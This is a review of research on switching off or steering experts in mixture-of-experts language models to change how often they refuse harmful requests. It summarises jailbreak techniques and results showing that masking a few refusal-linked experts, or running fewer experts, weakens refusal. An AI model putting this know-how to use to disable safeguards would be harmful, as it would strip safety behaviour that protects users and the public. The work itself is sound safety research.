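# Expert ablation as a safety intervention in mixture-of-experts language models

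## How mixture-of-experts models work and how an expert is switched off

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model whose layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each piece of text. Most recent models with openly released weights have this design (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026, *SafeStart*). Its appeal is that a model can have a very large number of parameters but use only a small part of them at a time.

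Expert ablation means making one or more experts contribute nothing. If a model's harmful answers depend on a handful of experts, switching those off would be a safety measure that needs no retraining, but the same operation is an attack if the model's refusals depend on the experts being switched off. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) suppressed experts that run more often during harmful answers and, in a second experiment, those that run more often during refusals. *SAFEx* (2025) reports what happens to refusal when experts that support it stop running.

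### Inside one layer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. An ordinary ("dense") model has one feed-forward network per layer, and every token goes through it. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer instead has E smaller feed-forward networks, called experts.

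Despite its name, an expert need not specialise in a subject that a person would recognise. Fayyaz and colleagues recount that the developers of Mixtral, an early open MoE model, found no clear experts for particular domains and concluded that syntax influenced the choice of expert more than topic did. The developers of OLMoE, another open model, did find experts that specialise in scientific writing or code.

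A small network called the router decides which experts run. It multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives every expert a raw score, or logit, z. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{z_j}}$$

The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores, a rule known as top-k routing, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight. In the notation of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues the whole layer computes

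$$y(x) = g_s(x)\,f_s(x) + \sum_{i \in T_k(x)} w_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

Here T_k(x) is the set of k selected experts, f_i(x) is the output of expert i, and w_i(x) is its weight. The first term is the output of a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing. Many models have no shared expert. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) supports using both kinds because shared experts can serve all kinds of task while routed experts are used selectively. The model adds y(x) to the vector that entered the step, so if all of a token's experts were switched off, that vector would still pass to the next layer, but without their contribution.

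Some models use the softmax values directly as the weights w, while others renormalize them, dividing each value by the sum over the selected experts so that the weights add up to one. Renormalization matters a good deal when experts are removed.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, appears throughout this literature. Qwen's release announcement lists 48 layers with 128 experts each, of which 8 run per token in each layer. That makes 6,144 experts in the model and 384 expert runs per token. About 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active at a time, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). Each layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of 8 experts, while a layer in Mixtral, with 8 experts and k = 2, has 28 possible pairs. Newer models continue the trend toward more experts. The cloud provider Vultr lists Qwen3.8 with 512 experts, of which 10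 routed experts and 1 shared expert run per token.

The table gives the layouts of six models that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested.

| Model | MoE layers | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts | Renormalizes weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| Moonlight-16B | 26 | 64 | 6 | 2 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 64 | 6 | 2 | no |
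| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | no |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 60 | 4 | 1 | no |

Counts of shared experts vary between papers. The single one in Qwen1.5-MoE is as wide as four routed experts, and *SAFEx* accordingly lists four.

### What "switching off" can mean

Researchers describe experts as disabled, deactivated, frozen or removed, but these terms cover operations that leave the layer in quite different states. *SAFEx* refers in one place to disabling the experts' outputs, though the procedure it defines acts on the router.

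An experimenter can switch off an expert by masking it, which means setting its router score to minus infinity before the softmax. The expert's probability becomes zero, so top-k routing selects the next-ranked expert instead, and the layer still runs k experts.

Zeroing removes an expert's contribution after routing. The router chooses experts as usual and may well pick the unwanted one, but the experimenter multiplies that expert's output by zero. No other expert replaces it, so its slot adds nothing to the layer's output.

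Deletion removes the expert's weights from the stored model. If it also removes the expert's row in the router, the result is the same as masking. If it leaves the row and replaces the expert's parameters with zeros, the result is the same as zeroing. Unlike masking and zeroing, deletion is permanent, because changing a setting cannot restore the expert.

Soft demotion, the method of Fayyaz and colleagues, also acts on the router, but it gives the unwanted expert a finite score. They convert the logits to log-softmax scores, which puts all layers on a common scale, and then set the expert's score to the lowest in the layer minus a small margin, such as 0.01. To promote an expert, they set its score to the highest in the layer plus the same margin. They argue that the margin should be small so that a promoted expert does not receive all the weight and reduce the mixture to a single path. A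 demoted expert is at the bottom of the ranking and will not run as long as k others are available, so in a model that renormalizes, soft demotion and masking give the same output.

Truncation lowers k, the number of experts the model runs for each token. It drops the lowest-ranked experts for each token separately, so an expert dropped for one token may run for the next. Engineers do this for speed rather than safety, and it takes a one-line configuration change in the common serving programs vLLM and llama.cpp.

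Editing keeps the expert active but changes its parameters through further training. This is not strictly ablation, but papers on safety experts often discuss the two together. In its survey of earlier work, *MASCing* (2026) distinguishes overriding the router with logits of plus or minus infinity from fine-tuning the safety experts themselves, which it calls expensive. The same survey describes GateBreaker, an attack that disables safety-related structures within individual experts.

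None of the router-based methods can switch off a shared expert, because the router never selects it. Masking, demotion and truncation therefore leave in place any safety-relevant computation the model performs there.

### A layer with four experts

In a layer with four experts and k = 2, the router scores for a token might be 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. The softmax gives 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08, so the first two experts run. With renormalization, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

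Now suppose the first expert is the one to switch off. Masking it brings in the third expert, and the second and third then have weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Zeroing it leaves only the second expert, still at its original weight of 0.27, and nothing makes up for the missing 0.73. Both operations "switch off expert 1", but masking gives a full-strength output from a different pair of experts, while zeroing leaves the layer's output with about a quarter of the usual weight.

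| Intervention | Experts that contribute | Weights with renormalization | Weights without renormalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 0.73, 0.27 (sum 1) | 0.58, 0.21 (sum 0.79) |
| Mask expert 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.62, 0.38 (sum 1) | 0.51, 0.31 (sum 0.81) |
| Demote expert 1 softly | 2 and 3 | 0.62, 0.38 (sum 1) | 0.43, 0.26 (sum 0.69) |
| Zero the output of expert 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Truncate to k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

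Without renormalization, even masking and soft demotion have different effects. Masking removes an expert from the softmax, so its probability is redistributed among the others. A demoted expert keeps a little probability, which leaves the experts that do run with less weight than they would have under masking.

Because k is fixed, promoting an expert into the top k also removes another. For example, if k is 2 and the experimenter raises the third-ranked expert's score to just above the top score, that expert runs with the first at nearly equal weight, and the second no longer runs.

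The example also shows why it is hard to say what caused a change in behaviour. When refusals drop after masking, the cause may be the absence of the masked expert or the presence of its substitute. Truncation has a different confound in a model that does not renormalize. Going from k = 2 to k = 1 removes the second expert but also lowers the total routing weight (the "gate mass") from 0.79 to 0.58, so the routed experts together contribute less to the output.

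Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues built controls that separate these effects. In the example, restoring the mass would keep only the first expert but raise its weight to 0.79. Attenuation would keep both experts but shrink their weights to 0.42 and 0.16, which add up to the same 0.58 that truncation leaves. A swap would replace the second expert with the third and keep the number of experts and the weights the same. On the three models where they found that truncation clearly weakens refusal, the loss of weight alone caused some of the weakening. Studies that report only how many experts were removed cannot show which mechanism was responsible.

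Masking an expert in layer 10, for example, also changes the vector that layer 11 receives, and therefore the scores that layer 11's router computes. These changes carry into later layers, so a single ablation can change which experts process a token in dozens of them.

### How to tell whether a model has become safer

The central measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Many papers call it attack success rate, even when the requests involve no attack. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compute it over 472 requests from two public collections, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. They present each request both plainly and inside jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. One jailbreak, refusal suppression, includes an instruction not to apologise or add disclaimers. Another, prefix injection,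 specifies the opening words of the answer.

*SAFEx* uses the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Fayyaz and colleagues report the share of responses that count as safe, which is one minus the harmful compliance rate under the same judge. The refusal rate differs from this because a vague reply that neither declines nor helps lowers the refusal rate without raising harmful compliance. Differences in all these rates are in percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 15% is five points.

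Each experiment produces thousands of answers, so another language model usually labels them. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, takes the request and the answer and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues give it the request without the jailbreak wording, plus the first 1,024 tokens of the answer. They also use the HarmBench classifier, which has a stricter criterion and returns "yes" only if the response contains a non-minimal instance of the behaviour in question.

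To test these judges, two people in that study labelled 587 responses without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They agreed on whether a response was harmful in 97.3% of cases. Against the first annotator's labels on Qwen1.5-MoE, Llama Guard 3 caught 98.8% of the harmful answers but also flagged about a third of those that were not harmful. Most of these false positives were partial answers, which go along with the request but stay vague or unusable. The HarmBench classifier caught 83.1% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the rest. Both judges therefore overstate the absolute rate of harmful answers, so comparing a modified model with its own original under one judge is safer than comparing figures across papers.

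Small changes in the harmful compliance rate are also suspect, because they can occur without any intervention. Calculations on a graphics processor vary slightly when requests arrive in a different order, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models with the prompts shuffled. Across 84 comparisons on seven models, the rate changed by up to 2.75 points. It changed by 3.6 points in one rerun of a model they added later.

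A model can achieve a harmful compliance rate of zero by refusing every request or by producing only gibberish. Three further measures guard against mistaking either behavior for an improvement in safety.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. The test prompts are harmless but sound suspicious. Fayyaz and colleagues use 100 of them, such as a question about how to "capture" precious moments, and search the replies for stock phrases like "I cannot". Phrase matching is crude, since a model can apologise and then comply, or decline in words not on the list. XSTest, a larger set, mixes safe prompts with unsafe ones.

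Coherence means that the output is still readable language. Fayyaz and colleagues have another model, Gemma-3-27B, rate the fluency of replies to harmless prompts on a five-point scale. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues count a response as degenerate if more than half of its three-word sequences are repeats.

Ability means scores on ordinary tests, most often MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

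An extreme case from their data shows what can go wrong when one of these is missing. They cut Qwen3-30B-A3B from eight experts per token to two, which lowered its GSM8K score from 92.7% to 3.1% and its MMLU score from 79.7% to 40.6%. Yet on the harmful requests under refusal suppression, the HarmBench classifier measured a 4.7-point fall in harmful compliance, and over-refusal on XSTest fell from 7.2% to 4.0%. Those two results alone would make the damaged model look safer and less prone to over-refusal. Llama Guard 3, judging the same answers, measured a 24.8-point rise in harmful compliance, but 65 of the 139 responses it newly labelled harmful were degenerate text. When output degenerates, the judges' labels become unreliable in either direction, and only the coherence and ability scores reveal the problem.

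## The case for turning down experts linked to harmful answers

The case for changing which experts run rests on the testable claim that a trained model uses somewhat different experts when it writes a harmful answer than when it refuses. If so, a developer could turn down the experts linked to harmful answers, or turn up those linked to refusals, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The change would require no retraining and would be easy to undo, because it is only a list of adjustments to the router.

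### Damping single neurons

The idea is older than its use on MoE models. *Whispering Experts* (2024) applies it to toxic language in dense models. In that paper, "expert" means a single neuron, not a subnetwork that a router can select. The researchers identified neurons associated with toxic text and compared setting their outputs to 0 (zeroing) with multiplying them by a fraction such as 0.5 (damping).

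The researchers tracked the toxicity of the model's output and its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In MPT-7B, a dense model with about seven billion parameters, zeroing neurons reduced toxicity, but the result depended heavily on how many were zeroed. Beyond about 2,000, both perplexity and toxicity rose. Damping by half worked on up to about 4,000 neurons, reduced toxicity further and preserved perplexity. As a control, the researchers damped random sets of neurons in five runs, and they concluded from the comparison that the selected neurons help produce toxic language.

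They conjecture that damping works better because it lets contextual signals keep passing through the network. A neuron that contributes to toxic text presumably has other functions too, and zeroing it removes them.

### Scoring experts by how often they run

The best-known attempt to do something similar with whole experts is SteerMoE, which Fayyaz and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The method relies on counting and requires no training.

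Fayyaz and colleagues start with BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that human annotators have labelled by type of harm. From each pair labelled unsafe, they build two texts that open with the same harmful prompt. One continues with a stock refusal from a list of twelve, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", and the other continues with the harmful answer from the dataset. They run the model over both texts and record which experts the router selects for each token after the prompt.

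For each expert i, they divide the number of answer tokens on which it ran, A, by the total number of answer tokens, N. They do this separately for the refusals (1) and the harmful answers (2), and the score is the difference between the two rates:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{A_i^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A_i^{(2)}}{N^{(2)}}$$

Suppose the refusals contain 1,000 tokens in total and the harmful answers 5,000. Four experts in one layer might then score as follows.

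| Expert | Runs on refusal tokens | Runs on harmful-answer tokens | Rates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 250 | 0.30 and 0.05 | +0.25 |
| B | 40 | 1,100 | 0.04 and 0.22 | −0.18 |
| C | 60 | 310 | 0.06 and 0.062 | −0.002 |
| D | 1 | 50 | 0.001 and 0.01 | −0.009 |

Expert A is associated with refusals and expert B with harmful answers. Expert C activates on five times as many harmful tokens as refusal tokens, but only because there are five times as many harmful tokens, so its score, the difference between its two activation rates, is close to zero. Expert D's activation rate is ten times higher in harmful answers than in refusals, but its score is negligible because it rarely activates in either. Fayyaz and colleagues chose a difference over a ratio because a jump from 1 activation to 50 may be noise, whereas a jump from 10,000 to 50,000 is hard to dismiss.

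To push the model toward refusal, the rule moves the experts with the most positive scores to the top of their layer's ranking and those with the most negative scores to the bottom. It applies both changes to every token, whatever the user has asked.

Scores in GPT-OSS-20B range from about −0.4 to +0.6, which is large given that each expert would run on only 12.5% of tokens if the router spread the work evenly. The experts with the biggest scores cluster in the middle layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the single token "Sorry" activates 45 of the 50 experts most strongly linked to refusal.

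Every refusal in the comparison comes from a list of twelve stock sentences, so an expert that merely handles apologetic phrasing would rank near the top. The score measures the correlation between experts and wording, and only an intervention can show whether these experts influence the decision to refuse.

### What promotion achieved

Fayyaz and colleagues intervened on six models and tested them on four sets of harmful prompts: 100 from a red-teaming competition (TDC2023), 100 from MaliciousInstruct, 500 from AdvBench, and 60 from StrongREJECT inside a jailbreak called AIM, in which the user asks the model to play an "Always Intelligent Machiavellian" chatbot. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers. The table gives the percentage of safe responses before and after steering, and the fluency score.

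| Model | Experts promoted | AIM jailbreak | TDC2023 | Malicious-Instruct | AdvBench | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15 of 6,144 | 7 → 27 | 98 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 99 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20 of 256 | 12 → 17 | 74 → 77 | 66 → 80 | 82 → 86 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 5 of 512 | 93 → 97 | 99 → 98 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 99 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 5 of 1,024 | 97 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99 |
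| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 of 768 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 of 4,608 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99 |

The headline gain of 20 points is for Qwen3-30B-A3B under the AIM jailbreak, where safe answers rose from 4 to about 16 on 60 prompts. This is a real improvement from changing the rank of 15 experts out of more than six thousand, but the steered model still answered nearly three quarters of the prompts unsafely.

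In 18 of the table's 24 combinations of model and prompt set, the unmodified model already gave safe answers at least 97% of the time, which left little room for improvement. In the other six, safety rose by between 3 and 20 points. The only decline in the table was one point, for Phi-3.5-MoE.

Mixtral is therefore the most informative model, since it started out answering many harmful requests. When asked how to falsely accuse someone of a crime, the original model listed the steps, while the steered version declined and explained the consequences for the person accused. Mixtral's gain of 14 points on MaliciousInstruct is well above the variation of up to 3.6 points between reruns that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured. Its gains of 3 to 5 points on the other sets are too close to that variation to add much evidence on their own.

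The side effects look small. All six models answered all 100 harmless prompts in every setting, and fluency never fell by more than a point. Both checks are lenient, though. The unmodified models also answered every harmless prompt, so the set may be too easy to reveal a modest increase in over-refusal. The fluency judge was instructed to ignore factual accuracy and task success, so a well-written wrong answer would get full marks.

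### Whether turning experts down did any of the work

Every gain in the table above comes from promotion alone, although the method also includes demotion. The appendix lists how many experts Fayyaz and colleagues changed for each model and task, and in the safe direction they demoted none in any of the six models.

Because k is fixed, promoting one expert displaces another. The displaced expert is the one that ranked last among the chosen k for that token, and it may have no link to harmful answers. The results therefore support turning up experts linked to refusal, but don't show whether turning down experts linked to harm would help. Promoting or demoting experts can also lower safety, and the only safety runs in the appendix that demote experts without promoting any are ones that lower it.

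Fayyaz and colleagues argue that demoting experts works better than promoting them. A typical MoE model runs fewer than a fifth of its experts on each token, so forcing one to run is a strong constraint, and an expert that matters for refusals should not run on every token of a recipe. Demotion leaves the router free to choose among all the other experts. Training also encourages these models to spread work evenly across experts, which should make it easier for similar experts to replace a demoted one. When the team changed up to 1,000 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, promotion damaged fluency after far fewer changes than demotion did. Oddly, the safe runs still rely on promotion, and the team does not explain why.

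In the closest experiment to the missing one, Fayyaz and colleagues targeted a different behaviour, sticking to a document supplied with the question even where it contradicts what the model learned in training. They compared expert activity on the same questions with and without the document. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they demoted the 500 experts most associated with answering from memory and promoted none. Accuracy rose by 4 to 17 points on all five tests of faithfulness to the document and stayed at 95% on a control test of ordinary reading comprehension. In OLMoE, demoting 50 experts raised accuracy by up to 12 points on three tests, left it unchanged on one and lowered it by 3 points on another.

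Demotion alone can move a behaviour in the desired direction, even when it removes 8% of a model's experts from use. The same approach could plausibly work for harmful answers. This is still an argument by analogy, and one relevant difference is that a model that loses its memory-linked experts still has the right answer in the document.

### Learning a mask instead of counting

*MASCing*, by Jona te Lintelo and colleagues, offers stronger evidence on harder attacks. The researchers object that counting activations discards too much information, because it ignores the order of the tokens and leaves out experts that repeatedly fall just short of the top k. Both matter in multi-turn jailbreaks, where an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

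Their method replaces the count with an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. This surrogate learns to predict the model's behaviour from the router's raw score for every expert in every layer, token by token. For the defensive version, the two classes of training examples are AdvBench requests that the model refused and conversations from a collection of human-written multi-turn jailbreaks, up to the point where the model first gave a harmful response. Training takes about five minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

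The researchers then freeze the surrogate and use it to search for a mask, a table S with one number per expert per layer. All entries start at zero. Gradient descent adjusts them until the surrogate, reading the shifted router scores, predicts a refusal for the training conversations:

$$S^{*} = \arg\min_{S}\; \text{(average prediction error)} + \lambda \sum_{l,e} |S_{l,e}|$$

The second term penalizes every non-zero entry, which pushes most of them toward zero, and the researchers delete any with a magnitude below 0.1. Of the remaining entries, positive ones count in favour of an expert and negative ones count against it.

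When the model is in use, the mask simply adds to the router's scores:

$$g'_{t,l} = g_{t,l} + \alpha\,\sigma_l\,\hat{S}_l$$

Here g is the vector of router scores for token t in layer l, σ is the usual spread of scores in that layer, and α sets the overall strength. The mask applies only while the model processes the conversation, not while it generates its reply.

Unlike SteerMoE's intervention, a shift does not decide for every token whether an expert runs. In a layer with k = 2, a spread of 1 and a strength of 1, a mask entry of −0.8 lowers the first expert's score by 0.8. If a token's scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, the first expert's score falls to 1.2, and it still runs, with less weight. If the scores are 1.1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the first expert's score falls to 0.3, and the third expert runs instead. The mask removes the expert only when its lead over the highest-scoring unselected expert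 is smaller than the shift.

The test set was MultiBreak, a different collection of multi-turn attacks from the one used in training. A model passed a conversation only if Llama Guard 3 found none of its responses harmful. Incoherent responses counted as failures, so a model could not score well by producing gibberish. The researchers also ran their own implementation of SteerMoE on the same conversations. The table shows safety as the percentage of conversations passed, and its last two columns give the side effects of the learned mask in percentage points.

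| Model | Unmodified | SteerMoE | MASCing | Refusals of benign prompts | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 52.8 | 59.6 | 84.8 | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.0 | 61.2 | 88.0 | +3.2 | −3.1 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 48.8 | 51.2 | 80.4 | +2.9 | −2.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47.6 | 66.8 | 77.2 | +4.1 | −5.3 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.6 | 59.2 | 80.8 | +2.3 | −5.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 51.6 | 58.0 | 87.2 | +3.8 | −3.1 |
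| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.2 | 52.8 | 89.2 | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Average | 52.5 | 58.4 | 83.9 | +3.3 | −3.8 |

The average gain of 31 points is far larger than any in the SteerMoE results. All seven models improved, even DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, which have shared experts that cannot be masked. Instead of refusing, the steered models often gave a safe reply on the general topic without the harmful part, which is more useful than a refusal.

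SteerMoE added only 6 points on average in this comparison, and on GPT-OSS-20B it did slightly worse than no steering. The comparison may understate the method's benefit, because a rival team ran it using attacks that SteerMoE was not designed to counter. Mixtral again improved the most, gaining 19 points.

The researchers also tested an adaptive attack. They told GPT-4.1 that the target had a static mask on its router and gave it up to ten rounds and five attempts for each of 100 harmful goals. GPT-4.1 rephrased its request whenever the target refused. Across the three models tested, the unmodified versions resisted the attack on 30.7% of the goals and the masked versions on 74.3%.

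These gains came with losses in general ability. The ability column averages MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions. Across all the masks in the study, IFEval scores fell most, by 3.0 to 5.9 points, and MMLU scores fell least, by 1.6 to 4.6. Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE lost the most ability in the defensive tests. The researchers attribute this to both models running only two experts per token, so swapping one replaces half of the expert computation.

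The over-refusal figures are all under five points because the researchers set each mask to the most effective strength whose side effects stayed within that limit. The benign prompts are general reasoning tasks, and harmless questions that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, would be a tougher test.

#### Do the particular experts matter?

*MASCing* tested whether any disturbance of the router makes a model more cautious. It took the finished masks for two models and shuffled the entries, keeping their number and size but assigning them to different experts. If disturbance were enough, the shuffled masks would still make the models more cautious.

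Shuffling the mask's entries left both models less resistant to attack than they were with no mask. Qwen3-30B-A3B withstood 47.2% of the attacks with no mask and 89.2% with the real one, but 41.1% when the entries were shuffled across the whole model and 45.7% when they were shuffled only within each layer. Phi-3.5-MoE withstood 57.6% with no mask and 80.8% with the real one, but 51.6% and 56.3% under the same two shuffles. This is the best evidence in the MoE work discussed here that the gain in safety comes from particular experts and not just from the amount of interference.

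Token order also mattered. When the surrogate read the tokens in random order, it still predicted behaviour about 88% to 89% of the time, but the masks it produced reached only 57.7% on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 64.1% on Phi-3.5-MoE. A surrogate can evidently predict well without finding the experts that matter, possibly because its two classes differ in form (single requests in one, long conversations in the other), which makes them easy to tell apart.

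The researchers also tried forcing the same selected experts into or out of the top k, as SteerMoE and *SAFEx* do. The average success rate fell from 83.9% with the graded shift to 69.0% with this rigid steering, which still beat SteerMoE by more than 10 points. The graded shift's advantage resembles the result for damped neurons, where partial reduction also did better than full removal.

However, the shift has to be the right size. All the chosen strengths lie between 1 and 2. At 1.5, Phi-3.5-MoE's success rate falls to 20.1%, far below where it started. Qwen3-30B-A3B keeps improving up to 1.75, then collapses to 23.1% at 2. A developer would need to tune the method separately for each model and would have little margin for error.

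These experiments show that changing which experts run can make a finished model considerably safer. Like SteerMoE's safe runs, however, they do not show how much of the improvement comes from turning down harmful experts. The masks in these experiments combine positive and negative entries, and the controls move the entries around without separating the two kinds.

### Removing harm-related weights

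The clearest evidence that removal alone can work comes from removing individual weights rather than whole experts. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, all of them dense. Engineers normally prune models, or drop whole experts, to save memory and computing time, but these researchers pruned weights to find out what they do.

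The team first collected harmful answers to AdvBench requests from a jailbroken copy of each model. They then estimated how much each weight W contributes to producing such answers:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the harmful answer a low probability. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W). A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score I(W) of −0.1, so zeroing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. The team therefore pruned the weights with strongly negative scores, except those that also ranked as important for a set of benign tasks.

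An estimate of how removing an expert would change the answer is a better guide to cause and effect than an activation count like SteerMoE's score, which only records which experts were running at the time.

Pruning between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers in all three models. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is some 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The team tested the pruned models under eight jailbreaks, including one that supplies the start of the harmful answer, and a pruned model would often go back to refusing even after that start. When the team also tried removing the model's ability to refuse, harmfulness still fell sharply, often because the pruned model produced incoherent text in response to a harmful request. This shows that pruning did more than make the models more likely to refuse. Pruning the next-ranked weights or a random set of similar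 size did not have the same effect.

The pruned models largely kept their abilities across a broad range of tests, with the biggest loss in following instructions. They were more likely to refuse harmless requests, such as those for financial advice.

Orgad and colleagues found that weights identified from one type of harm also mattered for others. Pruning the weights identified from malware requests, for example, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so a developer would not need a separate list for every danger. They also found that harm-related weights were easier to separate from useful ones after safety training than before it. In OLMo-3-7B, which has checkpoints available from every stage of training, the separation grew gradually, mostly after the model had learned from preferences between answers. A finished, safety-trained model is therefore the most promising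 place to try this kind of intervention.

Pruning did not erase the models' knowledge. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks, and fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples restored most of the harmful behaviour.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to experts. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B holds up to about 5 million weights, at least sixty times as many as Orgad and colleagues removed from all of Llama-3.1-8B. In an MoE model, the weights behind harmful answers might be concentrated in a few experts or spread over hundreds, with some in the attention layers, which the routers don't control. Switching off experts would be a reasonable substitute for pruning only if most of these weights are concentrated in a few experts, and even then it would remove a great many useful weights too.

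## The case that switching off experts weakens refusal

Ablation can remove useful weights, including those that make a model refuse. If refusal depends on a few experts, a developer who switches off experts for safety may disable those few by mistake, and an engineer who runs fewer experts for speed may disable them without considering safety. Ablation would then be a risky safety measure, but it would still be useful for diagnosis, because a fall in refusals after an expert is switched off suggests that the expert supported them.

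### Masking the experts that support refusal

*SAFEx* ran this test on four MoE models. It first recorded which experts run on plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of the same requests, and harmless requests. A ranking of experts by activity can change with the sample of prompts, so it drew several samples from each set and kept only the experts that ranked near the top in every sample.

The team removed every expert on the jailbreak list from the list for plain harmful requests. The remaining experts are active when the model usually refuses and less active during a jailbreak, so the team inferred that they control refusals. Masking them lowered the refusal rate by about 20 percentage points in every model.

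| Model | Experts masked | Share of routed experts | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after masking | Refusal rate under jailbreak, no masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.2% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 0.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 0.3% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 0.8% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

In Mixtral, masking two experts lowered the refusal rate by 19.6 points, about four fifths of the drop caused by the jailbreaks. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, masking 12 experts lowered it by less than half as much as the jailbreaks did, and the masked model still refused most harmful requests. Refusal in that model must therefore depend on more than those 12 experts.

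The first version of the paper, from June 2025, lacks the obvious control of masking 12 experts chosen at random. It uses random experts only in a separate experiment, which tests whether harmful requests can be identified from an expert's output. The *SAFEx* slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference describe masking as a test of whether the experts "causally enforce safety alignment", but they don't show random masking either. The conference abstract repeats the 22-point result for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

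One result in the first version partly makes up for the missing comparison. When the team selected experts without the repeated sampling, they masked 15 experts instead of 12, but the refusal rate fell by only 7 percentage points, to 86.6%. The choice of experts evidently matters more than the number. The results with shuffled masks in *MASCing* also support this. *MESA*, a defence presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, includes the missing comparison, disabling random experts as well as the 5 or 10 most safety-critical ones.

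The team ran no ability test after masking, which is harder to excuse. The selection rule never uses the list for harmless requests, and the team observed that experts behave similarly on harmless requests and plain harmful ones, so some of the 12 may be experts that the model needs for everything. The 22-point drop is good evidence that the model refuses less often, but weaker evidence that it gives more harmful answers, because vague or garbled replies also lower the refusal rate.

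### Are MoE models easier to jailbreak?

The same paper argues that reliance on a few experts makes MoE models more fragile than dense ones. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 48.4 points and that of Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the same family, by 27.8 points, from 92.6% to 64.8%. The two models are similar in total size, but the dense one uses about ten times as many parameters per token.

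Fang (2026), in *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), compared the same MoE model with Qwen3-4B, a dense model with a similar number of active parameters, and got the opposite result. Fixed jailbreak templates succeeded on 6.9% of attempts against the MoE model and 17.7% against the dense one. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 20.0% and 44.0%. This self-published preprint by a single researcher deserves less weight than a replicated result, but the reversal shows that the comparison depends heavily on which dense model is used. On present evidence, the MoE design may be neither more nor less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

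Fang also replaced the router's choices with random experts, and refusals fell from 100% to 8.4%. This disturbs the model much more than masking 12 random experts, because it changes almost all the experts that process each token. The model may well produce gibberish, which contains no refusals, so this result cannot replace the missing control.

### Running fewer experts for speed

Many operators have a reason to run fewer experts, though few would deliberately mask the ones behind refusals. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested how running fewer experts affects safety. They started from a recommendation by Chen and colleagues, who studied twelve MoE models and found that keeping about two thirds of the selected experts preserved 98.8% of accuracy on average. For a model that selects eight experts per token (k = 8), this means keeping six. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that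 this made text generation 15% to 28% faster when the server handled eight requests at once.

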